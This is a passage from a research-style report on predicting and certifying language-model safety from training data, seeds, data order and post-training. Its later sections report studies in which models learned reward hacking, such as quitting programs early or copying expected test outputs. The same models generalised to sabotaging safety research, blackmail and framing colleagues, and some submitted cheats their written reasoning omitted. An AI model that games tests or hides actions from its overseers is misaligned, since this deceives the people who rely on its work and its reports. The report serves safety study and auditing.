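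On an average pair of models from the same recipe, only about 0.2% of the prompts, or seven of the 3,211 that the team could compare, worked at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% on the other. A buyer who cares about the average failure rate can ignore seven prompts. But if a certificate states that certain jailbreaks do not work, seven exceptions would make it false for the new model, so the developer would have to repeat the tests after every pretraining run.

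### What the data does determine

A correlation of 0.811 is still high. Its square is 0.66, so one model's failure rates account for about two thirds of the variation between prompts in another run's failure rates. A tester looking for prompts likely to jailbreak the next model can therefore start with those that worked on the last one.

Much of this agreement has little to do with the recipe, because some templates and requests work on nearly every model. For the prompts built from templates, Chang and colleagues subtracted the average effect of each template and each request, leaving only how a model responds to a particular combination of the two. On this measure, models from the same run still correlated at 0.946, but the correlation fell to 0.421 for different runs of one recipe and to 0.365 for different recipes.

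The recipes may also share too much text to show the full effect of data. Magnusson and colleagues describe many of them as filtered versions or mixtures of the same sources. Six are filtered versions of the DCLM-Baseline corpus, and three more mix it with another corpus, Dolma 1.7. Three of the main sources, DCLM-Baseline, C4 and RefinedWeb, all come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

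Results from one unusual recipe suggest that a larger change in the data would matter more. The recipe keeps only the 3% of DCLM-Baseline documents that a classifier for educational content rates highest. Models from different runs of this recipe correlated at 0.794 with each other but at only 0.647 with models from other recipes. For this recipe, changing the data lowered agreement almost as much as changing the run did.

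The data also affects how often a model fails more than it affects which prompts the model fails on. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation in average failure rates among the 150 models to the recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed.

The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 12% to 70% for the recipe and from 16% to 59% for the run. It also depends on the judge: with Qwen3Guard instead, the recipe accounted for 23%, the run for 49% and the post-training seed for 28%. When the team counted only answers on which both judges agreed, the recipe and the run were about equal. The experiment therefore does not settle whether the recipe or the run matters more for the average.

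One model per recipe is a poor basis for ranking training recipes by safety. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, the result contradicted the ranking based on all six models per recipe in 23.4% of cases. Ordinary accuracy seems easier to predict. Magnusson and colleagues used small models to predict which of two recipes would produce the more accurate model with 1 billion weights, and they were right about 80% of the time with models less than a sixth of that size.

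### Whether larger models agree more

In theory, the influence of the run should shrink as models grow, because two models that perfectly matched the probabilities of words in their training text would give the same predictions whatever their seeds.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how closely real models approach this point. They used five seeds at each of the five model sizes in PolyPythias, the collection of fifty pretraining runs by van der Wal and colleagues. At 4,662 positions in ordinary text, they compared the probabilities p and q that two models assigned to the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

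KL(p, q) = the sum over all tokens s of p(s) × log(p(s) / q(s))

It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and grows as they move apart. The researchers found four phases:

- For about 16 steps, all models give nearly equal probability to every token.
- Until about step 256, they learn how common each word is and become much more alike.
- Until about step 2,000, they begin to use the context, each in its own way, and move apart sharply, although all of them keep getting better at prediction.
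- After that, they slowly become more alike again.

In the last phase, larger models converged faster. The smallest hardly converged and ended training about as far apart as they had begun. If the trend continued to the size of current chat models, two runs on the same data might agree much more closely than Chang and colleagues' runs did.

But the largest models in this comparison had 410 million weights, fewer than the 1 billion at which Chang and colleagues still found clear differences. Their results show no consistent trend with model size. The gap between same-run and different-run pairs was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. When they counted only harmful answers instead of all non-refusals, the gap was smaller at 150 million weights (0.064) than at 1 billion (0.165).

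Convergence was also uneven. Fehlauer and colleagues found that models agreed well on frequent words and grammatical words such as "the", but disagreed more on rare tokens at the end of training than at the start. The theoretical argument has a similar limit, because two models that imitated ordinary text perfectly could still disagree on prompts that almost never occur in it, including many jailbreaks.

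Van der Wal and colleagues found that the PolyPythias models' internal representations of grammar and meaning developed in similar ways across seeds. But agreement on individual multiple-choice answers fell from about 0.7 after 1,000 steps to its final level by step 10,000. The two abnormal runs were both at the largest model size, and the training loss jumped suddenly in both. An auditor could have seen these jumps in the training log but not in the corpus, which was the same for all fifty runs.

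At a larger scale, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights each, changing only the starting weights. Average scores varied little between runs. On HellaSwag, the mean was 70.1% and the standard deviation was 0.12 points. On HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems, the mean was 11.9% and the standard deviation was 1.75 points. These models had no safety training, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they would have shared the same jailbreaks.

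### How many runs it takes to certify a recipe

Suppose a regulator wants a certificate for a recipe and accepts repeated training as evidence. The developer trains k models with independently chosen seeds, and each takes the same safety test. If a fraction p of all models from this recipe would fail, the chance that all k pass is

(1 − p)ᵏ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

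p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

This is the calculation behind the 299 test inputs earlier, except that each trial is now an entire training run.

| Runs, all passing | 95% upper bound on the share of models that would fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | about 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Magnusson and colleagues provide three runs for each recipe. Even if all three succeed, most models trained with that recipe could still fail. For example, two of the ten PolyPythias runs at the largest model size were abnormal, and someone who picked three of the ten at random would have had a 47% chance of missing both.

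The bound also assumes that the test is reliable, and it covers only the variation the developer included. If all k runs use one learning rate and one type of chip, the bound does not apply to other settings.

Repeated pretraining is prohibitively expensive for large models. Madaan and colleagues used 256 Nvidia A100 chips for each run, which took 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds, or about 15,300 A100-hours. Fifty-nine such runs would take about 900,000 A100-hours, or 147 days on the same 256 chips, even though the models had only 7 billion weights and the training runs were short. According to *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the models that van der Wal and colleagues later retrained, 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million in computing.

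A certificate for an average needs fewer runs, because it can use the size of each result as well as whether the model passed. Chang and colleagues estimate that a single model's average failure rate typically differs from its recipe's average by 3.4 percentage points. Averaging three pretraining runs reduces the typical error in estimating the recipe's average to about 2 points. If the results follow a bell curve, the next model's failure rate would then fall within about 8 points of the three-run average 95% of the time. That is a useful prediction on the judge's scale, where the overall average is 53%. It is less reliable for a recipe that occasionally produces abnormal runs, because these do not fit a bell curve.

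Repeating only the post-training takes much less computing, but it can't replace new pretraining runs. For the models with 1 billion weights, one pretraining run took about 745 hours of computing on Nvidia H200 chips, and one post-training run took about 30. Estimating the recipe's average from four post-trained versions of one pretraining run leaves an error of 2.9 points, compared with 2.4 points from two pretraining runs post-trained once each. Even an unlimited number of post-trained versions of one pretraining run would not bring the error below about 2.7 points, because they would all share that run's quirks.

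## The same texts in a different order: path dependence in language model training

Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each training example moves it halfway towards a target. If the first target is 1 and the second is −1, the weight goes to 0.5 and then to −0.25. In the reverse order, it goes to −0.5 and then to 0.25. An auditor who knew the starting weight and both examples, but not their order, could not tell whether the final weight would be positive or negative.

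This is path dependence in its simplest form. For a starting weight w₀, targets a and then b, and learning rates η₁ and η₂, the final weight is

w = (1 − η₁)(1 − η₂)w₀ + η₁(1 − η₂)a + η₂b

The second step shrinks whatever the first one contributed, so at a constant learning rate the later example has more influence. If both learning rates equal η, swapping the examples changes the result by η² times the distance between the targets. For targets 2 apart, the change is 0.5 at a learning rate of 0.5, but only 0.02 at a learning rate of 0.1.

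A similar rule holds for language models. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, considers a model that takes one small step on each of two data sources, A and B. The weights after A then B differ from the weights after B then A by approximately

η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

where g is the slope of the loss on a source and H describes how that slope changes as the weights move. Sweeney calculated this quantity for pairs of sources and used it to work out which of two trained models came from which order. The answer was right in 92% of cases across four language models, where guessing would give 50%. The trace fades with further training, and the test requires both models, so it is little help to an auditor who has only one.

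### Six models that differ in their last 500 million tokens

A difference in weights matters for a certificate only if it changes behaviour. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) looked for such a change in how models respond to harmful requests. They took one checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about 1 billion weights, after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They made six copies and trained each on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of the earlier amount.

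Each copy received a different kind of text: ordinary web pages, web pages selected by another filter, discussions of how AI should behave, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational material. The safety text described harmful scenarios and included unsafe draft answers, with critiques or revisions of those answers.

All six copies then went through the same post-training. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, used 100,000 example answers, including refusals of harmful requests. The second used 60,000 pairs of answers, one better and one worse, to make the models more helpful. The team ran this post-training with three seeds.

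After supervised fine-tuning, the copies were hard to tell apart. On three sets of harmful requests, the web copy refused 89.5% on average and the safety copy 88.2%. Their scores on instruction following and general ability were also within about a point of each other, so a developer testing them at this stage would have had little reason to prefer either.

The second stage did not reward refusal, and both copies lost much of it. Lu and colleagues measure the loss as refusal erosion:

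refusal erosion = refusal rate before the later training − refusal rate after it

Erosion measures how far the refusal rate drops, so a high starting rate alone does not give a model a good score. The web copy's rate fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24.0. The safety copy started slightly lower but ended about 7 points higher.

The other four copies would have been hard to rank by reading their data. Mathematics and the second web corpus did not protect refusal from erosion. The discussions of AI behaviour did not protect it consistently, although they contained more explicit refusals than the safety text did. The synthetic educational material protected refusal on some tests, and after the second stage that copy's overall refusal rate was statistically indistinguishable from the safety copy's.

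### The same two corpora in both orders

The six copies differ in content, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of order. Lu and colleagues therefore trained two more copies on both the safety text and the second web corpus, with 500 million tokens of each. One copy received the safety text last and the other first. The table gives the refusal erosion in percentage points after identical post-training.

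| Set of harmful requests | Safety text last | Safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 34.8 | 50.7 |

The copy with the safety text first lost 15 points more on average. A data audit that ignored order would have produced the same report for both copies.

The team varied only the post-training across the three seeds, so the experiment does not show how much the result would change if they repeated the 500-million-token stages. Chang and colleagues' results on repeated pretraining suggest that it could change considerably, but the gap is in the same direction on all three sets.

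Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison of web and safety text, though not the order test, in other conditions. In one, they replaced the second stage with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to one kind of problem, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both copies learned this about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy. An auditor would have found only arithmetic in the data for this stage, yet refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 points in the safety copy.

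In another, they started from a checkpoint of Pythia-1B, a model from a different family. Erosion was 25.3 points with web text and 10.5 with safety text. This is weaker evidence, because the two Pythia copies already differed after supervised fine-tuning, with refusal rates of 84.3% and 79.6%.

### Limits of the protection

The effect depends on how large the last stretch of text is compared with everything before it. When Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens to later OLMo checkpoints, the protection (the web copy's erosion minus the safety copy's) nearly disappeared. These figures include some test prompts that overlap with the safety text, so the first figure is slightly higher than the 8.2 points implied above.

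| Tokens before the last stretch | Last stretch as a share of them | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | about 0.5 points |

The middle figure has a standard deviation of 4.5 points between seeds, so it is compatible with no protection. Shrinking the last stretch at the earliest checkpoint had a similar effect. The team still found a clear difference with 50 million tokens, but almost none with 5 million.

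Production models can have final stages in the range where the effect was strong. For example, Ettinger and colleagues used a 100-billion-token stage for Olmo 3 that was about 1.7% as long as the pretraining before it. But that stage mixed many kinds of text, and Lu and colleagues tested only models with about 1 billion weights.

The protected OLMo model also refused more harmless requests than the web copy, and its average score on four ability tests was 0.9 points lower. A classifier that judged the answers for harm found at most a weak difference between the two copies. On Pythia, the two copies refused harmless requests at almost the same rate (37.7% and 37.8%). A certificate about harmful answers would need its own test, because a higher refusal rate does not show that the remaining answers are less harmful.

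The team did not find what inside the models caused the difference. In a check with one seed, the second stage changed the weights of both copies by almost the same amount. Following earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, the team also measured an internal direction linked to refusal, but this measurement did not clearly distinguish the copies either.

Other experiments also found that the position of safety training matters, but later is not always better. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a two-task experiment by Ung and colleagues, in which models' safety declined more when task training came after safety training than when it came before. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied when safety text entered pretraining and then fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics. With standard text generation, models were safest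 when the safety text began after roughly 20% of pretraining, but with a different generation method called SafeBeam, starting at the beginning worked best.

### How the learning rate changes the effect of order

Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which can weaken the effect of order or even reverse it. The one-weight model shows both possibilities:

| Learning rate at steps 1 and 2 | Final weight, targets 1 then −1 | Final weight, targets −1 then 1 |
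|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

In the second row, the smaller second step exactly offsets the advantage of coming last. In the third, the learning rate falls so much that the first example dominates.

Chen (2026), in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights. The fine-tuning data were mathematics problems from two sources. One source gave the correct answers, and the other added one to each correct answer. No problem appeared in both sources, so they never contradicted each other directly, but nothing indicated which convention applied to a new problem.

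Chen arranged the same examples in ten orders and trained with each order under two learning rate schedules. In one, the rate fell to zero along a smooth curve, and in the other it stayed constant. The table shows, for some of the orders, the share of the model's answers that followed the second convention, counting only answers that followed one of the two.

| Order of the two sources | Falling learning rate | Constant learning rate |
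|---|---|---|
| Mixed within every batch | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Alternating every step | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Alternating every 27 steps | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Alternating every 54 steps | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| All of the first, then all of the second | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Without the last two rows, the highest and lowest of the remaining eight orders differed by 0.222 at a constant learning rate and by 0.042 at a falling rate. The second difference is too small for an experiment with three seeds to separate from noise.

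The falling learning rate did not remove the effect of the most extreme order, in which all of one source came before the other. This may be partly because the rate returned to its peak when the second source began. In a separate check, Chen found that restarting the schedule without changing the order moved the share by 0.116. Pretraining and post-training stages also run in separate blocks, one after the other, often with their own learning rates, so their order may still matter even if the rate falls within each stage.

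Order affected which convention the model used much more than how many problems it could solve. With the falling rate, the total share of answers matching either convention varied across the arrangements by only about 10% of its average, so a test that accepted both conventions would have missed the change in convention. When Chen added a marker to each prompt saying which convention to use, the effect of order almost vanished. The marker specified what the original data had left open, much as an extra training point determined the answer in the two-weight example.

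The comparison of schedules covers one model and one artificial dataset, but pretraining experiments also show that the effect of order depends on the learning rate. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion weights on text sorted from low to high quality. This order clearly beat random order at a constant learning rate, but much of the advantage disappeared when the rate fell during training, as it usually does.

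*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) goes further and reports that changing the learning rate schedule can reverse which data order works better. In one experiment, researchers pretrained a model with 630 million weights on 200 billion tokens of web text, then trained it on another 21 billion tokens, a fixed share of which was mathematics. When the learning rate fell throughout this second stage, the model predicted mathematical text better if the mathematics came early, mixed with web pages, but when the rate stayed constant, it did better if all the mathematics came at the end. The best results came from keeping the rate high until well after the mathematics had begun and lowering it only near the end.

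These experiments measured prediction and benchmark scores, not safety, but they show that an auditor cannot safely assume the final data has the most influence. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports that models strongly overfitted to the end of their data when the learning rate stayed constant or fell only to a tenth of its peak. When the rate fell to zero, the model had its lowest loss on batches slightly before the end. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) reports that the best position for a block of high-quality data depends on the training settings and can be well before the end.

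Order can matter far more in a network trained from scratch on a narrow task. In *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026), a small network trained on arithmetic reached 99.5% accuracy with two fixed orders of its examples but only 0.30% when the same examples were reshuffled.

### When order seems to matter little

Several language-model experiments found that the order of training texts had only small effects. In *What Should Data Teach?* (2026), researchers gave a model the same selection of early training texts in three orders. Its later perplexity, a measure of prediction error, ranged from 7.67 to 7.70. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three planned orders based on properties such as word frequency. The models went through the same broad phases of learning with every order, and the differences between orders were smaller in larger models.

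*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) examines which texts move a model's weights towards their final values. It covers 18 sets of training runs and variants from the Pythia family, including repeats by van der Wal and colleagues. Literary texts contributed relatively more early in training, and scientific and technical texts more later. This pattern was broadly stable across seeds, apart from one abnormal run. Changing the data order disturbed it somewhat more than changing the starting weights.

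This result is compatible with Lu and colleagues' findings. The repeated Pythia runs used different random shuffles, which spread every kind of text throughout training, while Lu and colleagues moved an entire corpus from one end of a stage to the other. Nishida and colleagues also measured distances between weights, which they note do not directly measure changes in behaviour. Two models could show the same broad pattern and still refuse different requests.

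Even random shuffles can matter when two models are close. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) traces part of the effect to AdamW, the algorithm most developers use to update the weights. AdamW keeps running averages of recent slopes, so an example goes on influencing the updates after its own step. Over a short stretch of training, an early example has more time to do this than a late one. The effect of order therefore shrinks in proportion to the learning rate η rather than η², so lowering the learning rate reduces it more slowly than in the one-weight model.

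Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on two mixtures of mathematics and code, using 25 shuffles of each. A comparison based on one shuffle of each mixture would have contradicted the average result 43.7% of the time at the highest learning rate and 16.5% of the time at the lowest. The average differences between the mixtures were tiny, so these results suggest caution about close comparisons but don't show that shuffling usually changes how a model behaves.

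### What an auditor needs besides the corpus

The formula for the one-weight model contains the two examples, their order, the learning rates and the starting weight. An auditor trying to connect a corpus to a particular language model needs the same information on a larger scale.

A record of the training sequence has to show which documents went into each batch, or at least which corpus was used at each stage. Developers can keep such records. Nishida and colleagues could match training examples to the intervals between 154 saved checkpoints because the Pythia models come with their data order. Recovering the sequence from a finished model is much harder, although some information remains. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that a model's internal activations indicate how recently it learned something. According to Chen's summary of the experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on six datasets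 in turn and could distinguish names learned early from names learned late with about 90% accuracy.

The schedule has to give the learning rate at every step, including any restarts between stages. The schedule can also affect later training. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) found in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* that models pretrained without lowering the learning rate performed better after supervised fine-tuning.

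The starting checkpoint matters most when a company fine-tunes a model that someone else pretrained. The company may be able to show an auditor every example it used and still know little about the earlier training. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) describes models that trained on the same English text in the second half of pretraining. Those that had spent the first half on code, mathematics, German or Finnish predicted English less well than those that had started with English, partly because they had trained on less of it. Lu and colleagues recommend that developers report what a checkpoint was last trained on along with its test scores. If training continues directly from the checkpoint, the auditor also needs AdamW's stored averages, because they affect the next updates.

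As with OPEN-1B, full records do not replace testing. Lu and colleagues knew the history of their web and safety copies from the shared checkpoint onward, but still had to run the second stage of post-training to learn how much of its refusal behavior each would lose.

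## Insecure code and reward hacking: how the instruction around an example changes what is learned

A fine-tuning example for a chat model consists of a request and an answer. The same answer can affect the model very differently depending on the request or instruction before it. The best-known evidence is from *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025), which reported that training a model to write insecure code made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

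### The same code, with and without a reason

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a dataset that paired 6,000 requests for Python programming help with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not warn them about the flaws. Models fine-tuned on these examples praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

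Researchers usually measure this effect with eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" Another model scores the answers and classifies those below a threshold as misaligned, meaning they conflict with what a well-behaved assistant would say. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that after training on the insecure code, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts contained cues that suggested programming.

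Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. The first paired the original requests with secure code. The second kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment on the standard questions.

A program that scans answers for security flaws would give the same report on the original dataset and the teaching dataset, because the answers are identical. An auditor who also read the requests would notice the difference, but would have needed an experiment like this one to learn how much it changed what the model learned.

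The teaching dataset still caused some misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on it with seven seeds and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they added wording to the questions about preparing class materials, which resembled the training requests, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the same wording. For GPT-4o trained on the teaching dataset, the rate was 0.3%, so the result depends on the model as well as the data.

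Diluting the insecure code with good examples can hide the problem in a similar way. GPT-4o trained on mixtures with up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary prompts. But when told to put its answer in a Python template, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time after training on 20% insecure code, and 25.0% of the time after training on 90%. Certifying the model on ordinary prompts alone would have missed nearly all of this misalignment.

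A data audit can make such tests more effective. Dubiński and colleagues point out that testers who do not know about the bad training data are unlikely to guess which cues bring out the behaviour. An auditor who finds insecure code in a corpus can tell testers to try programming prompts.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

If a request for flawed code limits the damage, a developer might add such a request on purpose. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inoculation Prompting* by adding one sentence to the system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation. The sentence asks for the unwanted behaviour, and the training answer stays the same. The developer then removes the sentence before deploying the model.

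Their simplest experiment used math problems with answers written in Spanish and in all capital letters. They fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-7B on these answers three times, each time with a different system prompt, then tested all three models with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant. Be concise."

| System prompt during training | Answers in English capitals | Answers in Spanish without capitals |
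|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 2% | 0% |
| "You always respond in Spanish." | 75% | 0% |
| "You always speak in all-caps." | 0% | 96% |

The first model learned to answer in Spanish and in capitals. The second mostly answered in English capitals and the third mostly in ordinary lower-case Spanish, although no training answer was in English or in lower case. The results also depended on the test prompt. When it didn't include "Be concise", the second model answered in English capitals only 35% of the time.

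Tan and colleagues then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every example in the insecure-code dataset. Across three runs of GPT-4.1, this almost eliminated misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the models still wrote insecure code. The same sentence also reduced misalignment from a dataset in which an assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on those answers without the sentence had caused some misalignment, even though an auditor searching them for harmful content would have found none.

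Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, tested the method on four other kinds of data. In one, every training answer was a program that passed the single test shown in the request but did not solve the problem in general. They added instructions asking for this kind of program. With two of the four instructions, the trained model solved new problems correctly more often than it had before training.

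Small changes in wording can undo much of the benefit. Wichers and colleagues also trained a model on conversations in which the user's answer to a mathematics problem was always right, which taught it to agree with users who were wrong. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this tendency, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. An auditor would have little reason to treat the two instructions differently.

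The outcome can also depend on the random seed. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 ten times on a dataset that included 90 answers consistent with Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, models trained on this data called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers to a prompt with the same unusual formatting as those examples. The inoculation instruction, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", suppressed this in nine of the ten runs. But when the researchers tested the nine successful models with "When roleplaying, be funny!", some never identified as Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time.

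### Explanations for the effect of framing

One explanation is that training makes the model more like the kind of assistant that would write the training answers. A malicious assistant would add security flaws that nobody requested, so training on such answers may make the model behave more maliciously in general. If the user asks for the flaws, an ordinary helpful assistant could have written the same code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* supports this explanation by identifying features inside models that are linked to a misaligned persona and affect how strongly the misalignment appears.

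Tan and colleagues propose a more general mechanism. Training changes a model most when the training answers are unlikely under its current weights. An instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour makes those answers more likely, so training on them does less to change how the model behaves without the instruction.

Wichers and colleagues express a similar idea as a formula:

change in ordinary use = k × (T* − Tₛ)

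Here T* is the level of the behaviour that training pushes towards, and Tₛ is the level the untrained model shows when given the instruction. The factor k measures how well a change learned with the instruction carries over to ordinary use. For example, suppose all the training answers cheat and the untrained model cheats 80% of the time when told to. If k is 1, training with the instruction raises cheating in ordinary use by 20 percentage points. If the untrained model never cheats without the instruction, training on the plain requests raises cheating by 100 points.

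The formula also suggests a way to choose an instruction before training that takes little compute. In four of five cases, instructions that produced more of the bad behaviour in the untrained model tended to give better protection, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The fifth case fits the theory less well, because some instructions protected the model even though none made the untrained model cheat in the samples. Those instructions may have made cheating answers more likely, but not common enough to appear.

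Another experiment by Tan and colleagues shows that an instruction's effect can depend on earlier training. They first taught a model to answer in German when the system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers with the Alice prompt, and it continued to speak Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the model spoke German as Bob too. So an auditor who read only the second dataset could not have predicted which language the model would speak as Bob.

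Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona explanation and argue that the misalignment is ordinary generalization from data. They predicted where it would appear from a model's internal activations before fine-tuning, using the distance

d = 1 − cos(a, c)

where a is the activation produced by a test prompt and c is the average activation over the training prompts. The closer a test prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. Models that the researchers had simply told to be evil showed no such pattern, which suggests that fine-tuning does more than switch on an evil character.

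The format of the training data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote datasets in another format but kept their content, for example by turning bad medical advice into Python functions, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. This agrees with Dubiński and colleagues' finding that prompts resembling the training data bring out more misaligned behaviour.

This is the most promising result for anyone who wants to predict behaviour from data, but it has limits. The calculation needs the starting model, so it can't be done from the dataset alone. It ranks prompts by risk but does not give a failure rate. The reported correlation uses scores averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and is probably weaker for individual prompts. It is also unclear whether distance can explain why the teaching dataset has almost no effect on answers to ordinary questions, even though it pairs the same code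 with similar programming requests.

Some of these effects also appear to be stable across training procedures. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that misalignment usually increased as models fitted the harmful data more closely, and that different learning schedules made little difference. Path dependence therefore seems to matter less here than in the experiments on the order of safety text.

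### Cheating on programming tasks

In all of these experiments, the researchers prepared the answers before training, but in reinforcement learning a model can discover bad behaviour for itself. One common form is reward hacking, where the model earns a high reward without doing the task as intended. For example, it may make a program quit before the tests can detect its mistakes.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, studied the consequences of reward hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They told a model about possible cheats, through either synthetic documents or hints in its prompt, and then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat. It also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals, although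 the programming tasks had not asked for any of this.

The team then told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still cheated, but Dubiński and colleagues report that the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%, and that Anthropic has started to use the method in training Claude. Ordinary safety training was less reliable, removing the misalignment on chat-like tests but leaving up to 70% of it on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

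Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result in *Shallow Beliefs* using Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. A model could pass by quitting early or by copying the expected outputs into its program, and the prompt included hints about both. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

The misalignment score was an average of ten scores from simulated situations, including chances to blackmail someone and to frame a colleague for a violation, with 0 meaning no misalignment. The five runs with ordinary instructions scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with an instruction that called reward hacking acceptable also cheated, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that had never learned to cheat.

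Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this message before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. Afterwards the model's answers were favourable to reward hacking, even when challenged in a debate. After reinforcement learning, the four runs with these documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, all worse than any of the five runs without them, although a reader of the documents might have expected them to protect the model as the instruction had.

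The researchers suggest that pretraining had already linked cheating to other bad behaviour, and that the new documents strengthened this link instead of breaking it. They were able to create a new link by training a model on texts that associated reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences. Learning to cheat then made the model reason that way more often. Both sets of documents changed what the model learned later, but only the second did so in the direction its content suggested. The experiments cover one model and one set of tasks.

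Other replications have been less consistent. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained open models at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Many of the models learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment varied. Two runs of a model with 7 billion weights, which differed only in their random seed, framed a colleague in 65% and 39% of tests. The team found no measurable benefit from inoculation, but cautions that misalignment was too rare and the margins of error too wide to conclude much from this.

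### What an auditor can inspect when the model writes the data

In the formula f = A(S, r, h), the training data S is an input. With reinforcement learning, the run itself produces part of S. At step t, a model with weights wₜ writes an episode eₜ, which is one complete attempt at a task, and the training program updates the weights:

eₜ = an attempt by the model with weights wₜ
wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + an update that depends on eₜ and its reward

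The updated weights generate the next episode, so each episode depends on the earlier ones, and a second run with a different seed produces different episodes.

Before the run has produced any episodes, an auditor can inspect the tasks, the instructions and the rules that assign rewards. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, this would have revealed the incorrect tests, the hints and a reward rule that a program could satisfy by quitting early. Fixing such faults is worthwhile. The researchers also trained models on a version of the tasks without the loopholes, and those models did not learn to cheat.

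But finding a loophole does not show that a model will use it. Golechha and colleagues gave four models synthetic documents about the same cheats and trained them on the same tasks, without hints in the prompt. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither of OpenAI's two open models did. An auditor can also overlook a loophole that the model later finds.

Once training begins, the developer can log the episodes and their rewards. An auditor reading the log can see whether the model has started to cheat and ask the developer to stop the run. The log also has to record which episodes changed the weights. Jose and Stastny used an algorithm called GRPO, which makes several attempts at each problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If every attempt in a group succeeds by cheating, the rewards are all the same and the weights barely change. A random sample from late in the log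 could therefore consist mostly of episodes that taught the model almost nothing, while the important ones come from the short period when only some attempts cheated.

The written reasoning in an episode can also omit a cheat. Golechha and colleagues found episodes in which a model reasoned about an honest solution, then submitted a cheat it had not mentioned. This happened more often when they penalized the model more strongly for moving away from the starting model. An auditor therefore has to check the submitted program as well as the reasoning.

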